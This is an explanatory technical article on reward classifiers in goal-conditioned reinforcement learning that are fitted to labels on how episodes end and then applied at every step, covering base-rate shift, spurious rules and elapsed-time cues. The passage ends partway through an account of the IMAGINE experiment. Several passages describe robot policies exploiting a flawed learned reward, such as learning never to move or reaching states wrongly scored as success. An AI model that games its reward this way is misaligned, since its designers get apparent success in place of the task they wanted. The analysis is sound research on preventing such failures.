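# Reward functions learned from final states and applied to intermediate states in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

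## Learning a reward from how episodes end, and what it should say earlier

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training changes the policy to collect more reward over an episode, which is one attempt from a starting state to a stopping point. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so engineers fit a model to human judgements and use its output as the reward. People mostly judge how an episode ended, but the learning algorithm applies the model to every state along the way. A model that is nearly perfect on final states can give inaccurate rewards for earlier ones.

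The problem is clearest in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one policy to pursue many goals and so needs a test of success for each.

### Goals, episodes and sparse reward

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state s_t and a goal g and returns an action. The goal can be a target position, a photograph or a sentence such as "put the cup on the shelf". *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by adding three things to an ordinary environment: a set of goals, a reward function R(s, g) and a termination function Z(s, g), which marks whether the episode counts as over for goal g. The policy maximises the expected sum Σ γ^t R(s_t, g), where the discount factor γ makes later reward count for less. The sum runs over every step of the episode, so R needs a value at the intermediate states s_t as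 well as at the final state s_T.

The simplest choice of R is binary and depends only on whether the state satisfies the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats each goal as a predicate f_g(s) that returns 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not, and the agent receives −1 at every step where the predicate returns 0. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives a reward of 1 when the state is within a set distance of the goal and 0 otherwise. Researchers call such rewards sparse because an unskilled agent receives the same value at nearly every step.

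Sparse rewards are slow to learn from but hard to specify wrongly. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) released a set of simulated robot tasks in which success with a box means bringing it within 5 cm of the target. With the right training method, policies did better on these tasks with a sparse reward than with one that measured distance to the goal. Plappert and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a distance reward biases the policy towards going straight for the target, when it might do better to grip the object properly before turning it.

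### A classifier in place of a formula

In a simulator, the test f_g is a line of code, because the program has access to the box's position. A real robot has camera images, and deciding from pixels whether a cup is on a shelf requires a separate perception system. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual solution, in which a user supplies example states s_n with labels y_n, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a neural network learns to predict the label. When the network also takes the goal as input, it is a reward classifier p(s, g), a learned function whose score between 0 and 1 is used in place of f_g(s).

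Training picks the network's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N labelled examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y_n log p(s_n, g_n) + (1 − y_n) log(1 − p(s_n, g_n)) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example. If the label is 0 and the score is 0.6, the example adds −log 0.4, about 0.9, to the sum. A score of 0.99 on the same failure adds 4.6, so confident errors increase the loss far more than hesitant ones. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when p(s, g) equals the share of positive labels among the training examples with that state and goal. The sum includes only labelled states, so on a state that resembles none of them, the loss constrains the score only indirectly, through how the network generalizes from the states it was trained on.

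Methods differ in how they turn the score into a reward. Singh and colleagues use its logarithm, log p, and so does *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots. *PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning method applied to four assembly tasks, gives a reward of 1 at any step where the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 at all others. The choice affects which errors in the score matter. Scores of 0.01 and 0.84 both give a reward of 0 under the threshold, but under the logarithm they give −4.6 and −0.17, so the policy has a strong incentive to reach states with the higher score.

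### One judgement per episode, a score at every step

Developers label only the ends of episodes mainly because labelling every state takes too much work. Singh and colleagues point out that a training run collects tens or even hundreds of thousands of states. They grant that labelling all of them would give a very accurate reward, but call the labour impractical; a person gave their own robots between 25 and 75 labels in a whole run. Judging each episode once, when it is over, reduces the work, and some developers choose tasks that can be judged this way. *MT-Opt* (2021), a system that trains one robot policy on many tasks, uses only tasks that an observer can judge from the last image of an episode, and its success detector takes a final image and returns a probability of success. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues,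 2020) presents IMAGINE, a simulated agent that likewise learns its reward from descriptions of final states alone.

If labels cover only final states, a builder might try giving reward only at final states too. Trott and colleagues do this by ending an episode when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps, so a single reward, r(s_T, g), covers the whole trajectory. But stopping at the moment of success requires checking for success at every step. In their simulations, a distance formula is enough for this check. On a robot with a camera, the reward classifier has to do it, and a single false positive, a state scored as success when the goal has not been achieved, ends the attempt early and records it as a success.

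Another option is to run every episode to a fixed length and give a reward only at the last step. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) define such a reward in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, with an infinite penalty if the state at the final time T differs from the goal and zero at every other step. They have to add the time step to the state because otherwise the same state would get different rewards at different times. They note that such a reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about".

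Hindsight relabelling depends most heavily on intermediate scores. It reuses a recorded transition for a goal other than the one the agent was pursuing, which is valid because the goal affects the agent's actions but does not affect how the environment responds to them. In the algorithm of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the agent runs an episode with goal g and stores each transition with the reward for g. The algorithm then picks a substitute goal g′, which in the simplest version is whatever the final state achieved. It stores every transition again with the reward recomputed for g′, so an episode that failed to reach g can serve as a successful example of reaching g′.

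Relabelling can help a lot. In a toy problem where each action flips one bit in a row and the row must match a target, a standard algorithm could handle rows of up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling could handle 50. Relabelling requires a reward function that accepts any state with any goal. Plappert and colleagues call this a necessary requirement, and Matthews and colleagues explicitly assume oracle access to such a function.

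A learned classifier can be wrong, and relabelling uses it many times per episode. A 50-step episode stored with its original goal and one substitute needs 100 rewards. Matthews and colleagues update on all 512 goals of their largest benchmark at once, which would require 25,600 rewards for an episode of the same length. If people label only final states, they have judged none of the state-goal pairs that involve an intermediate state.

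### A cup on a shelf

Suppose, for example, that a robot following a fixed policy has 50 steps to put a cup on a shelf. At step 30 its gripper holds the cup above the shelf. At step 40 it releases the cup, which lands on the shelf nine times in ten and otherwise falls to the floor. If the cup is on the shelf, the withdrawing arm passes close to it at step 45 and knocks it off one time in five. The robot never has time to pick up a fallen cup, and nothing else changes before step 50. A person then looks at the scene and labels it 1 if the cup is on the shelf.

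The set-up resembles a standard simulated task, Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, in which a robot arm has 50 steps by default (two seconds of simulated time) to move a block to a target on the table or in the air. The episode continues after the block reaches the target, so the robot must keep it there.

What should a classifier return at step 30? The question has at least four defensible answers.

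The score could mean that the goal holds now, which is f_g(s_t). *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) uses human labels with this meaning. Annotators marked every frame in which the task was solved, and the label went back to zero if the robot accidentally undid its work. For the robot agent *RoboCat* (2023), annotators marked the moments when a task passed from unsolved to solved or back, which gives the same labels.

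The reward at an intermediate state could mean that the goal has held at some point so far. Metaworld's *Evaluation* rules, for a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, count an episode as a success if the success flag is 1 at any step. The simulator documentation in ManiSkill's *Setup* distinguishes success_once from success_at_end. If the arm puts a cup on a shelf but knocks it off at step 45, the episode counts only towards success_once. A classifier that sees only the present state cannot reliably compute a reward that depends on earlier states. A photograph of a cup on the floor does not show whether it was on the shelf five steps earlier.

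A third candidate is the outcome probability, the chance that the episode will end in success if a given policy continues from the current state. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) distinguishes this from "holds now" in its notation. It uses p(e_t | s_t) for the probability that the current state solves the task, and p^π(e_t+ | s_t, a_t) for the probability that policy π solves it at a future step, with nearer steps weighted more heavily. The cup example uses a simpler version that counts only success at step 50.

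The probability of an outcome depends on the time remaining as well as on the policy. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that under a time limit, the value of a state depends on how many steps remain. In a small grid world with three-step episodes, an agent that wasn't given the time remaining learned to head for the nearest goal even when it could not arrive in time. Similarly, a cup above the shelf is promising at step 30, but the same pose at step 49 means the episode is about to end in failure.

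Finally, the score could be the fraction of the task done, measured on a scale that somebody has to invent. Here, picking up the cup counts as half of the task and setting it down as the other half. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, point out how much the choice of scale matters. When a robot backs away to get a better grip, the score may fall on a scale based on resemblance to the goal but rise on one fitted to elapsed time.

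| Meaning of the score | Step 30, cup held above shelf | Step 40, cup set down | Step 45, cup still standing | Step 45, cup knocked off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal holds now | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal has held at some time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome probability | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraction of the task done | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At step 30, two risks are still ahead, and the chances of getting past them are 0.9 and 0.8, so the probability of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. By step 40, only the second risk remains. A classifier that returns 0.72 at step 30 is right about the outcome probability, but using that output with a cut-off of 0.5 to decide whether the cup is already on the shelf gives a false positive.

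The outcome probability can also be higher than the "holds now" value. Liang and colleagues observe that after a robot loses something it had achieved, the expected return can stay high if recovery is likely. If the robot has 100 steps and some skill at picking cups off the floor, the outcome probability after the cup falls at step 45 might be 0.6, while "holds now" is 0.

### Why endpoint labels fit more than one meaning

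At step 50 the policy has no moves left. The chance that the episode will end with the cup on the shelf is 1 if the cup is there and 0 if it is not:

P^π( f_g(s_T) = 1 | s_T ) = f_g(s_T)

"Holds now" and the outcome probability agree on every final state, whatever the policy. A classifier is endpoint-trained if its builder fitted it only to labels for how episodes ended. If its training inputs are also final states, the cross-entropy loss covers only states where the two quantities agree, so a network that computes either one has the same loss. Training on more episodes would not distinguish them, and neither would a test set made up only of final states. A perfect result on 100,000 final states is equally compatible with a score of 0 and a score of 0.72 at step 30.

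Endpoint labels are somewhat better at ruling out the other two candidates. An episode in which the arm reaches the goal and then knocks the cup off ends with label 0, and enough such episodes rule out "has held at some time". An episode that runs out of time with the cup in the gripper also ends with label 0, although half of the task is done, and such episodes help rule out the other candidate. The labels can rule out each candidate only if the data contains the corresponding kind of episode.

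If each episode stops at the first success, no cup can be knocked off afterward. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) uses this rule in its formal analysis, where a successful state leads at once to a terminal state that the agent never leaves. Before the first success, "holds now" is then 0 at every step, however promising the state. The paper's proofs depend instead on whether success is still reachable from those earlier states.

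This argument has a limit, because endpoint labels do determine the score on states that also occur as endings. Suppose the classifier doesn't take time as an input, and a clumsy early policy often runs out of time with the cup above the shelf. Those endings are labeled 0 and look just like step 30 of a good episode, so the loss pushes the score for that pose towards 0, which is the "holds now" value. But endpoint labels don't determine the score on states that rarely or never end an episode, and a good policy passes through many of those. Adding time as an input, which an outcome probability needs, leaves more inputs unlabeled, because the pose at step 30 and the pose at step 50 become different inputs and only the second has a label.

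Some practitioners give every earlier state in an episode the same label as the final state, which defines what the classifier should output at those states. The share of positive labels at a state is then the share of episodes passing through it that ended well, so the classifier learns the probability of success under whichever policy collected the data.

With examples of success and no labelled failures, even "holds now" is underdetermined. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov show why with Bayes' rule, where the subscript U marks the user who collected the examples:

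p(e_t = 1 | s_t) = p_U(s_t | e_t = 1) · p_U(e_t = 1) / p_U(s_t)

The examples show how common a state is among successes but not how often the user was in that state at all, p_U(s_t), so a method has to make an assumption about p_U(s_t). Many methods implicitly assume that the user visited each state as often as the robot does. In the paper's example, a person mostly puts things away at eye level and a robot mostly works near the floor. If the robot's method assumes that both visit states equally often, the robot would conclude that high shelves are the more satisfactory place for a cup.

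### Choosing the target

The meaning a builder should choose depends on the job. Relabelling and stopping both call for "holds now", because both use the classifier in place of f_g. Exploration favours the other meaning. *MURAL* (2021), a method for learning rewards from examples of success, addresses the problem that an ordinary success classifier can drive the score of all intermediate states to 0. Under "holds now", that score is correct for every state short of the goal, but *MURAL* treats it as a defect because an agent that has never succeeded gets no hint of which states lie on the way. Singh and colleagues also list as an advantage of log p that its value often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal.

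When the reward at every step is an outcome probability, the robot in the cup example has no reason to let go of the cup. Suppose a classifier without a clock returns the outcome probabilities in the table, and the robot receives them as its reward from step 30 to step 50. A robot that holds the cup above the shelf for all 21 steps collects 21 × 0.72, or 15.12. A robot that sets the cup down collects 7.2 before the release and, on average, 0.9 × (5 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.8) = 7.92 from then on, also 15.12 in total. The totals are equal because an outcome probability already averages over everything the policy may do next, so continuing with that policy cannot raise it on average. Under "holds now", the hovering robot collects nothing and the robot that sets the cup down collects 8.82 on average.

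A builder cannot tell whether a reward of 0.72 at step 30 is an error without first choosing what the reward should measure. Reward misgeneralisation means that a learned reward fits its training labels but gives wrong values on states unlike those it was trained on, so the term applies only if there is a right value. For goal-conditioned agents, that value nearly always represents whether the goal holds now, because the classifier replaces a reward that tests the present state.

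## How a classifier can be right about endings and wrong about earlier states

A classifier can make almost no mistakes on final states and many on earlier ones, because the two groups contain different states in different proportions. This can happen even if the builder has decided that the score means "the goal holds now".

### Two distributions and one error rate

Consider a policy that runs many episodes of 50 steps, each with 51 states, s_0 to s_50. The final-state distribution d_T(s) is the share of episodes that end in state s. The visited-state distribution d_all(s) is the share of all recorded states, from any step, that equal s. With several goals, s stands for a pair of state and goal. Let e(s) be 1 if the classifier's verdict on s is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error rates on endings and on all visited states are:

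E_T = Σ d_T(s) e(s)

E_all = Σ d_all(s) e(s)

Multiplying and dividing each term of the second sum by d_T(s) gives:

E_all = Σ d_T(s) w(s) e(s), where w(s) = d_all(s) / d_T(s)

The error on all visited states is therefore the endpoint error with each ending weighted by w(s), which statisticians call importance weighting. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, give the general form for any pair of training and test distributions and the condition it requires. For episodes, this means that every visited state could also occur as an ending. If a state never ends an episode, d_T(s) is 0 and the weight is undefined.

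The condition can fail only when w(s) is too large. Every final state is also a visited state, so w(s) is at least 1/51, but it has no upper limit.

Suppose a classifier is wrong about every state in one region, such as the states where the gripper holds the cup just over the shelf, and right about all other states. If the region contains 1% of final states and 30% of visited states, the weight there is 30, and the classifier's error is 1% on final states and 30% on visited states. On a test set of 1,000 final states, it would make about ten mistakes, and most builders would accept it.

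Real models make mistakes on poses like this. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a video whose last frame shows a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, gave the video 5 out of 5.

A builder can use the weights to estimate the 30% from labelled endings alone, but the estimate is poor. Each of the ten or so mistakes adds 3 percentage points to it, so chance variation in their number gives a standard error of about 9 points. Labelling 24 states picked at random from whole episodes would give as precise an estimate as labelling 1,000 endings. With only 100 labelled endings, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the region, which would make the estimated error zero.

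*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes the general problem that a few examples, or even one, can have weights so large that they dominate the result. The usual guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, and the paper notes that this condition often fails in practice.

The calculation also assumes that the builder knows the weights. With camera images, the builder has to estimate them from data, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply with the number of dimensions. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. Both assumptions are unsafe when some states almost never end an episode.

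Weighting the training loss may help even less than weighting a test. Gogolashvili and colleagues recount experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which class weights affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated positives from negatives. This is to be expected, because an example the network already fits has almost no loss, and multiplying that loss by 30 changes little.

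### Coverage, base rate and meaning

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, find that researchers use "distribution shift" for several different mismatches. They treat a gap between the states in a data set and the states a policy visits as a problem of data coverage, since the environment may not have changed. The cup, the camera and the goal are the same at step 30 as at step 50. But three things can differ between endings and earlier states, and they need different remedies.

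Some states never occur as endings. The time-limit experiments of Pardo and colleagues include an extreme case, in which an agent starts in state A and can either stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it gets a reward of -1 for every further step there. The best policy is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. Every episode under this policy ends in B, but the agent spends nearly all its time in A, so a classifier trained on those endings has no examples of A.

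According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a reward model should be accurate even on states the agent has never visited, so that the agent explores good trajectories and avoids bad ones.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) distinguishes two ways that a learned reward can go wrong on states the training data doesn't cover. First, the model may have learned a rule that fits the training data but isn't the intended one. If people demonstrate keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop, the model may learn "avoid laptops" when they meant "keep liquids away from electronics". Second, the model may have learned the right preference for the training objects but still give arbitrary values to new ones. A wrong rule produces the same mistake every time, so the mistake is easier for a policy to exploit and for a tester to find.

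The **base rate**, the share of states in which the goal is achieved, is often much lower among visited states than among endings. Suppose each episode stops at the first success, half of the episodes succeed, and episodes contain 25 states on average. The base rate is then 50% among endings and 0.5/25, or 2%, among visited states. Relabelling with many goals can also lower the base rate. If each state satisfies 5 of 512 goals and the algorithm scores it against all of them, the base rate is about 1%.

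Two common measures of a classifier depend on the base rate. Precision is the share of predicted successes that are real, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of real successes that the classifier finds. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives both from the recall, the false positive rate FPR (the share of failures scored as success) and the ratio r of successes to failures:

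precision = recall / (recall + FPR / r)

F1 = 2 × recall / (recall + FPR / r + 1)

Take a classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and apply it to 1,000 endings and to 1,000 visited states:

| | Endings, base rate 50% | Visited states, base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 20 |
| Real successes found | 475 | 19 |
| Failures | 500 | 980 |
| Failures scored as success | 25 | 49 |
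| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 475/500 = 0.95 | 19/68 = 0.28 |
| F1 score | 0.95 | 0.43 |

The classifier's error rate on each class is unchanged, and so is its accuracy, but 72% of the rewards it now gives are for failures. A builder who looks only at accuracy would miss this problem, while one who looks only at F1 might wrongly conclude that the classifier has stopped working. To keep precision at 0.95 with a 2% base rate, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

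Precision falls less when successes last. In the cup example, 72% of episodes end with the cup on the shelf, and the cup is on the shelf in about 17% of all visited states. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision falls from 0.98 on final states to 0.80 on all visited states.

A change in base rate can also reverse a comparison between two models, as Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. Suppose a more cautious classifier has 70% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its F1 score on endings is 0.82, below the earlier classifier's 0.95, but on visited states it scores 0.80 and the earlier classifier scores 0.43. Picking the model by its F1 score on endings therefore gives the worse one for scoring every step. Brabec and colleagues recommend measuring recall and the false positive rate, which do not depend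 on the base rate, and calculating precision from them for whatever base rate applies. F1 scores on intermediate states are hard to interpret without these rates.

The probabilities need adjusting too. If the classifier is well calibrated on endings, a score of 0.85 means odds of about 5.7 to 1 that the goal holds. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 2% divides those odds by 49, which reduces the probability to about 0.10. A state now needs a score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being a success. Williams points out that a different class ratio in the training data shifts the threshold without changing how the classifier ranks the states. A builder can therefore correct for the base rate by moving the threshold, without retraining.

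This correction works only if successes and failures each look the same at earlier steps as they do at endings. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls this case prior probability shift, and *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) shows why it is easier to handle. The weight depends only on the label, so the builder needs two numbers instead of one for every state. In the example, the weights are 0.04 for successes and 1.96 for failures. Episodes rarely meet the condition exactly, because a failure at step 30 often shows a promising approach, while a failure at step 50 often shows a cup on the floor.

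A classifier's label may mean one thing at the end of an episode and something else earlier. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) changes the meaning deliberately. Its reward model, eVTA₀, takes the history of an attempt so far and estimates the probability of success. Training moves each estimate towards the estimate at a later step, so information about the final outcome spreads backward through the episode.

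*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a change in the relation between inputs and labels concept shift, and describes it as the hardest type of dataset shift because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of that kind. Reweighting the labelled endings cannot correct it, because "holds now" and the outcome probability agree on every ending, so no choice of weights can distinguish them.

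### What unlabelled states can't show

A robot records its intermediate states, so a builder has plenty of unlabeled ones, but they are not enough to identify the change. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input's chance of being a success stays the same.

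In the table, the classifier scores 68 of the 1,000 visited states as successes. If only the base rate has changed, 19 of the 68 are real successes. If instead the mix of states has changed but a positive score is as reliable as it was on endings, about 65 (95%) are. The unlabelled data fit both explanations. Checking 20 of the 68 by hand would distinguish them, since the builder would expect to find about 6 real successes in the first case and 19 in the second.

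### Two rules that agree on every ending

A classifier can label every final state correctly and still misjudge earlier states if it learns the wrong rule. Suppose the training data comes from a slow version of the cup robot that never drops the cup or knocks it over. Its successful episodes end with the cup on the shelf and the arm back in its rest position, while its failed episodes run out of time with the cup still in the outstretched gripper. A classifier could fit these labels with either the rule "cup on shelf" or the rule "arm withdrawn".

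| State | "Cup on shelf" | "Arm withdrawn" |
|---|---|---|
| Ending, success: cup on shelf, arm at rest | 1 | 1 |
| Ending, failure: cup in outstretched gripper | 0 | 0 |
| Start: cup on table, arm at rest | 0 | 1 |
| Just after release: cup on shelf, arm still above it | 1 | 0 |
| After an accident: cup on floor, arm at rest | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the arm leaves its rest position at step 10, releases the cup at step 40 and is back at rest by step 46. The rules then disagree at steps 0 to 9 and 40 to 45, which are 16 of the 51 states in a successful episode, or 31%, but they agree on every final state. A robot rewarded by the second rule would get the most reward by never moving.

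*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) formalises the problem by defining a set of near-optimal functions, those whose expected loss on a data distribution p is at most a small tolerance ε. For small ε, any two of these functions give nearly identical predictions on data from p, so a held-out test set drawn from p cannot show which is better. In the paper's example, a data set shows cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both label this data perfectly, but a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would distinguish them.

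Ordinary training produces one of these rules and gives no sign that there were others. Lee and colleagues note that it tends to produce the rule based on the most salient features. They cite chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these X-rays show the thin drain used to treat the condition, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. In a camera image of the cup robot, the arm may well fill more of the picture than the cup.

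*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) finds the same ambiguity in practical systems for computer vision, medicine and language, where models with equally strong held-out performance behaved very differently in deployment.

Reward models for text can also learn the wrong rule. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses a task in which the model picks the odd one out of five foods. The training data covered one category. If that category was fruit, for example, four items were fruits and the fifth was not, so the rule "not a fruit" always gave the right answer. A reward model trained only on this data often did no better on other categories than random choice, which is right one time in five.

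### The clock as a feature

Elapsed time is an especially easy feature for a classifier to rely on. Suppose the classifier receives the step number, and each training episode stopped at the first success or at step 50. All failures then end at step 50, while successes end earlier, except for the occasional success at step 50 itself. The rule "fewer than 50 steps have passed" therefore classifies final states almost perfectly, but it classifies every earlier state as a success.

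If every episode lasts 50 steps and the classifier takes the step number as an input, that input is always 50 in training, because the classifier is trained only on final states. Its score at step 30 therefore depends on how the network happens to respond to a step number it was never trained on.

Removing the step number may not be enough if the model receives a history of images. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested robot policies that had to repeat an action a set number of times and then press a button. The robot worked at a steady pace in the demonstrations, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy on one task and 80% on the other. When Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds, success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 episodes on one task and from 44 to 10 on the other, mostly because the policy pressed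 the button too early.

Two further tests identified the cause. When the robot paused but did not store the frames from the pause in memory, success returned to within three episodes of the original level. Running the time stamps 1.5 times too fast, without any pause, reduced success on the first task to 18 of 50 episodes, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. A policy trained without time stamps succeeded in only 21 and 14 of 50 episodes with pauses, because the paused frames took up places in its memory, which samples frames evenly over time.

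These were policies, but a reward model given a video has access to the same cue. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had models that process both images and text rate task progress in each frame of a robot video. When the frames were in order, the models tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot did. Such numbers are nearly correct for a good demonstration, so good demonstrations don't expose the fault. Ma and colleagues got much better estimates by shuffling the frames, which forces the model to judge each frame by its content. They kept the first frame in place because many videos are also physically plausible in reverse.

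### How the stopping rule decides which endings exist

The rule for ending episodes determines which final states the classifier is trained on. If episodes have a fixed length, the final states include some where the robot succeeded and then undid its success, and some that show whatever the policy does after it finishes. Once the policy is fast enough to finish early, few final states show the robot approaching the goal. If the cup robot's episodes instead stop at the first success, every successful final state shows an open gripper right above the cup, so the classifier could learn to detect an open gripper at the shelf.

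*Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation for the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, explains that when an endless task stops at a time limit, the last state is not a true terminal state, because the agent could have continued from it. But a policy that knows the limit can behave differently as the limit approaches. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a fixed time. It hopped efficiently for most of the episode, then threw itself forward and fell, in what they call a "photo finish", so its final states were unlike most of the earlier ones.

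Stopping at a random step would avoid much of this. If the stopping step is equally likely to be any from 0 to 50, and the policy can neither observe nor affect it, the endings have the same distribution as the states of a full 50-step run, so every weight w(s) is 1.

The reward model can also determine when an episode ends. *Robometer* (2026) ends an episode and marks it as a success when the model's success probability at the latest step exceeds 0.6. Every state that exceeds this threshold becomes an ending, including false positives. If a person reviews and labels those endings, the labels cover the false positives too.

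A stopping rule can also hide a bad reward. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning policies and rewards from human data, warns about tasks that end on success or failure. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when it falls, any constant positive reward teaches the agent to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, where the episode ends at the top of a hill, any constant negative reward teaches the agent to get there. The reward model therefore only has to learn the correct sign. Similarly, suppose a cup classifier returned 0.5 at every step and a separate, accurate sensor ended the episode on success. The reward log p would be −0.69 per step, so the robot would learn to finish quickly even though the classifier contains no information about cups.

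*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed variable-length episodes from its experiments for this reason, and the imitation library recommends evaluating learned rewards only on fixed-length episodes. Fixing the length makes the test of the reward fairer, but it doesn't add states on the way to the goal to the final states the classifier learns from.

### When the shift does no harm

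Applying the classifier to earlier states does not always cause errors. An agent with many goals ends its episodes in many different situations, and an ending for one goal is often an intermediate state for another. If some episodes have the goal "hold the cup above the shelf", their successful endings look just like step 30 of an episode with the goal "put the cup on the shelf". Failed episodes from early in training add more variety to the endings.

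Suppose one episode in ten has the goal of holding the cup up and ends in the region where the classifier was wrong. The region's share of endings rises from 1% to about 11%. If its share of visited states stays at 30%, the weight falls from 30 to about 2.8.

This works only if people label each ending for goals other than the one the robot was pursuing. The label "the cup is above the shelf, as requested" does not record that the goal "cup on shelf" is unmet, and a classifier that takes the goal as an input could learn a separate rule for each goal without inferring this. If the labels record every goal met at the end, and the classifier treats all other goals as unmet, the held cup becomes a negative example for "cup on shelf".

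Statistical theory supports the optimistic case under certain conditions. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true function. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that, in kernel ridge regression, a well-specified model converges to the true function as the data grows, with or without importance weights. If no setting gives the true function, unweighted training converges to the best approximation for the training distribution, which can be poor for the test distribution. Larger models come closer to being well specified, which is one reason to expect a large network to have less of this error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of well-specified problems, no method beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor.

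But a well-specified model can still learn "arm withdrawn". The error bound in that paper is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples and I_S and I_T measure how much information the training and test inputs carry about the model's parameters. The bound requires an inverse of I_S, so the training data must be informative about every parameter. For example, a simple classifier might add a × (cup on shelf) to b × (arm withdrawn) and turn the sum into a probability. If the two features are equal in every ending, the labels determine only a + b. The model can represent the correct rule, with b = 0, but I_S has no inverse, and more endings of the same kind will not help.

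Endings with only one of the two features help, such as a cup on the floor with the arm at rest, or a cup on the shelf with the arm still above it. A few may not be enough for ordinary training. Lee and colleagues first trained several classifiers that disagree with each other, then used labels from the new distribution only to choose between them. In experiments where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly, this method did better with 4 of those labels than two standard fine-tuning methods did with 128.

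The argument from diverse endings therefore holds when the label always means "the goal is met now", the input contains the information needed to check this, and the model can represent the check. It also requires that every feature that usually accompanies success appear without success in a fair number of endings, and that success appear without the feature in a fair number of others. Having many goals and many failures makes this likely for the positions of arms and objects, but not for the step number in fixed-length episodes, which is the same in every ending.

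Singh and colleagues write that a policy trained on a classifier can learn to reach states that the classifier wrongly classifies as successful, and that the only way to prevent this with a fixed data set is to supply negative examples covering the entire state space. This requirement is stricter than the theory demands, since a model with the right features can be correct on states it has never encountered. Their concern is still reasonable, because a policy that searches for high scores can end up spending most of its time in a region that once made up 0.1% of visited states.

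## Testing the classifier on every step: the IMAGINE experiment

Colas and colleagues used IMAGINE to test directly whether endpoint training works in practice. They trained a reward classifier only on final states and tested it on states from any point in an episode. The classifier did almost perfectly on goals from its training set and much worse on new ones.

### How IMAGINE learns its reward

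IMAGINE acts in Playground, a simulated two-dimensional square containing three objects. The objects come from 32 types, such as dog, cactus, sofa and water, and vary in colour, size and position. The agent can move a hand and grip things. It can make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and plants grow by bringing them water. A simple grammar generates 256 achievable goals, such as "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow green animal". Colas and colleagues kept 64 of them out of training to use as new goals.

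Learning the reward takes five steps:

1. The agent picks a goal and acts for one episode, storing every transition in a memory for the policy.
2. A hard-coded "social partner", which stands in for a human caregiver, takes the final state s_T and returns every training goal that is true of it, such as "grasp red cat" and "grasp any red thing".
3. The agent stores s_T as a success for each of these goals. It also stores s_T as a failure for every other goal it has heard of so far.
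4. Every 1,200 episodes, the classifier trains on these stored endings. A fifth of the examples for each goal are successes.
5. To train the policy, the program draws transitions from anywhere in past episodes, substitutes other goals and uses the classifier to compute the rewards.

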